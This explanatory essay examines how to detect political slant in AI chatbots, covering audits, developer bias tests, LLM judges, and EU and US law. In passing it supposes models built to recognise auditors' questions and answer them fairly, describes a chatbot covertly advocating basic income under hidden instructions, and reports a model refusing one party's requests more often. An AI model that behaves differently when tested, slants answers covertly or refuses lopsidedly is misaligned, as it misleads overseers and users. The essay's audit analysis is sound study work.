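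Warnings are hard to time well outside an experiment. Both research teams showed theirs immediately before a conversation about the issue, but a voter who saw the same notice every time she opened an app would probably stop reading it. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the bias did not reduce its effect. A company that had slanted its model on purpose would also have little reason to display an effective warning.

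Disclosure can also affect how people see the sponsor of a message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People considered openly persuasive outreach less acceptable than informational outreach and trusted the organisation behind it less. They also judged outreach by a chatbot more harshly than outreach by a person. A campaign that has to disclose that it is using a chatbot to persuade people may therefore damage its reputation, which gives it a reason to use AI less or to hide its use.

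### What repeated questions reveal

An audit can replace a general suspicion with evidence about a particular model. The auditor sends the model the same questions every week and scores the answers for slant. If the answers become more slanted, something must have changed in the model, its instructions, the software around it or the web pages it retrieves.

Chance also changes the answers, so the auditor has to ask each question many times. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 repeats. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 20 times what the housing bill in Marta's city would do, and eight of the answers (40%) call it the "density bill". A week later, 12 of them (60%) do. The margin of error for the difference between two such weeks is about

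> 1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.31

or 31 percentage points, so a rise of 20 points could easily be due to chance. If the auditor asked 100 questions 20 times each, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, and an average rise of 20 points would be unmistakable. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to detect a large change on one question, but a small change shows up only across many questions.

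Regular audits have already found changes that no company announced. Metaxa and Engler's project recorded what may have been a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on content about Israel in August 2025. They also cite a four-month project that found sudden changes in chatbots' answers about the 2024 US presidential election a few months before the vote. Neither finding proves that a company changed its policy. But researchers can't ask a chatbot what it would have answered months ago, so they can investigate such changes only if someone recorded its answers at the time.

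### What an audit can miss

An auditor who uses new accounts could miss a slant that appears only when the model has information about the user's politics. The Princeton researchers avoided this problem by testing ChatGPT through volunteers' own accounts, but that takes much more work than sending questions from a program.

Outside auditors may also test a different version of the model from the one people use. Metaxa and Engler point out that companies surround their models with filters that can alter or block a request, and that a phone may run a smaller model than a desktop computer. A dishonest company could also try to recognise auditors' questions and have its model answer them fairly. Some social media companies have taken legal action against researchers, and Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect people who audit AI systems from similar action.

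The hardest problem may be the sheer variety of questions. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot with hidden instructions mentioned basic income in 3.4% of its conversations. An auditor who held 20 ordinary conversations with it would have had a 50% chance of seeing no mention at all:

> (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.50

One or two mentions wouldn't look suspicious either. After 1,000 conversations the auditor would have about 34 mentions, but would still need to think of counting them and compare the total with that from a version of the chatbot without the instruction. Auditors find the slants they think to look for, so someone who had tested this chatbot on abortion, immigration and gun control might have found nothing wrong.

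### Developers test their own models

Developers can test the whole system, including the parts that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, such as requests for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A language model judges whether the two replies are equally deep, engaged and well supported. It also records whether each reply acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

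In Anthropic's tests of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

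A model can score high and still have a deliberate slant on one subject. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, an average of nine per topic, so a model that failed all nine pairs on housing and passed everything else would score 99.3%. The test also depends on requests that come from opposing perspectives. Marta's question about what the housing bill would do has no opposing version, so a model could write equally good essays for both sides when asked and still call the bill the "density bill" in its ordinary answers. The test covers only single replies, mostly on US politics, and weights every topic equally, however many people care about it.

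The company also wrote the questions, trained the model to meet the same standard and used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the main judge. To limit the conflict of interest, it published the questions and the judge's instructions so that others could repeat the test, and it used GPT-5 as a second judge. The two judges agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test. Two competitors scored higher than Claude, which is some evidence against simple favouritism.

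Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are fair, since two models with the same political lean could make the same mistakes. Judges can also disagree about what the standard means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that judges disagreed most about Llama 4. As a judge, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A model that writes a speech for one party and politely evades the same request from the other could therefore pass or fail, depending on the judge.

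Anthropic has since reported higher scores. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and announced a broader review with three outside organisations. The company's October 2026 statement on the midterms reported 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website. The site found no published information on the number of prompt pairs, the judge or the margin of error for that result.

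The Stochastic Parrot ran its own test of two Claude models, using 36 pairs and judges from outside Anthropic. The judges rated the models as even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is consistent with a true rate of 99%, but with so few pairs it is also consistent with a rate in the 80s. Repeating a single pair was more informative. In ten attempts for each side, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write an email to a neighbour seven times for the Republican side and once for the Democratic side. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, though one pair isn't enough to judge how the model treats the parties in general.

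OpenAI has also tested its own models and found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any previous one, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to politically charged. An OpenAI model scored the replies for five faults, such as a model expressing a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias than in earlier models, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real replies showed any sign of political bias.

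This test includes neutral questions, so it is closer to Marta's situation than Anthropic's is. The estimate for real replies is less reassuring than it seems, though, because most replies have nothing to do with politics. If politics came up as often in ChatGPT as in Claude, where it accounts for 5.75% of US conversations, one biased reply in 10,000 would mean about one in 600 political replies. That would still be low, but the estimate depends on OpenAI's definition of bias and on its own model to detect it.

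Other election tests measure how models respond to misuse by users. Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests and reports that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated attempts to run influence operations, which manipulate public opinion through fake personas or invented content, the figures were 94% and 90%. Progress on bias doesn't guarantee progress on misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than its predecessor but worse at handling influence operations over several messages.

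In its October statement, Anthropic also reported that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations it analysed, or about five, contained requests that broke its election rules. This figure is not evidence about the model's slant, because a user can receive a slanted answer without breaking any rule. The official voting information described in The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) is not evidence about slant either, because it doesn't affect what Claude writes about a candidate.

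### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act and a US executive order are the main rules relevant to political slant in language models. The Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever the companies are based.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on manipulative techniques | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in the EU | Since February 2025 |
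| AI Act: high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of systems intended to influence votes | August 2026 in the original timetable; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| US order on "woke AI" | Federal agencies and the companies that sell them language models | Since July 2025, with detailed guidance from December 2025 |

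The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only those that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to campaign for the mayor might count as a deceptive technique, but a slant that a model picked up from its training text probably would not, because nobody chose it.

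Even if the slant were deliberate, the other conditions would be hard to prove. In the basic income experiment, eight weeks of hidden advocacy had no detectable effect on support for a monthly payment. A regulator would have to show a clearer effect without being able to randomly assign voters to a slanted chatbot. The ban is therefore better suited to a few severe cases of deception than to a small slant in millions of answers.

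The high-risk category includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Their suppliers must manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. The category would cover a chatbot that a party built to win over voters. But a system's intended purpose depends mainly on what its supplier says in instructions, advertising and technical documents, and the supplier of a general chatbot will describe it as an assistant. A company that hid its political aim would therefore tend to keep its chatbot out of the category. Under the Commission's proposed delay, these duties would not yet apply in December 2026.

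The rules for general-purpose models come closest to covering an undisclosed slant. All developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks to society. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation among those risks. Metaxa and Engler think this could include manipulating a model's political answers.

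It is doubtful whether the code covers an ordinary left or right lean, since it is mainly about strategic manipulation of many people. The Commission's powers may matter more than the code's wording. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it could examine more than the model's answers, which outside auditors can't do. It would first need a reason to investigate, which a public audit could provide.

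The US order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Companies can meet part of this requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results.

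The order doesn't cover the chatbot that Marta uses at home. It could affect her indirectly, because companies often sell the same underlying model to agencies and the public, but a company could also give federal users a different system prompt. The order is about deliberate choices, so it wouldn't clearly cover an accidental slant. Metaxa and Engler cite a review by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, that found proposed state laws on election misinformation from chatbots but none that had passed.

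### A government's own slant

Someone has to decide what counts as biased under a rule against political bias. If a government decides, it can impose its own slant and call it neutral. The US order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and names no equivalent on the right. Metaxa and Engler call the order misguided and harmful. They also mention a prediction by Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, that future laws may stop chatbots from giving information about reproductive rights. The Chinese government controls what companies publish much more tightly, which may explain DeepSeek's refusals on sensitive topics.

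Political pressure can also influence developers without a binding rule. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test of even-handedness while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The pressure may not have caused the test, because Anthropic had trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and had published bias assessments since February 2025, months before the order. Still, a company that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to measure the kind of bias the government complains about.

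The usual reply is that models can be biased without rules too, because a few companies decide how they answer, and voters can't appeal against those decisions or even see them. A government can also regulate the process without prescribing the answers. For example, it could require companies to publish their complete system prompts, record every change, and let researchers with different political views test the public version. If such a rule had applied to Grok in May 2025, outsiders could have read the instruction about South Africa, and no official would have had to decide what a neutral answer on the subject was.

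This reply is convincing for disclosure rules but less convincing for compulsory bias tests. If a law required every chatbot to score at least 95% for even-handedness, somebody would have to choose the topics, the opposing sides and the judge. A governing party could choose questions that made its own position look like the centre, or leave small parties out of the test. Governments can also misuse disclosure rules by enforcing them only against companies they dislike, but anyone can read a published system prompt and judge it for themselves.
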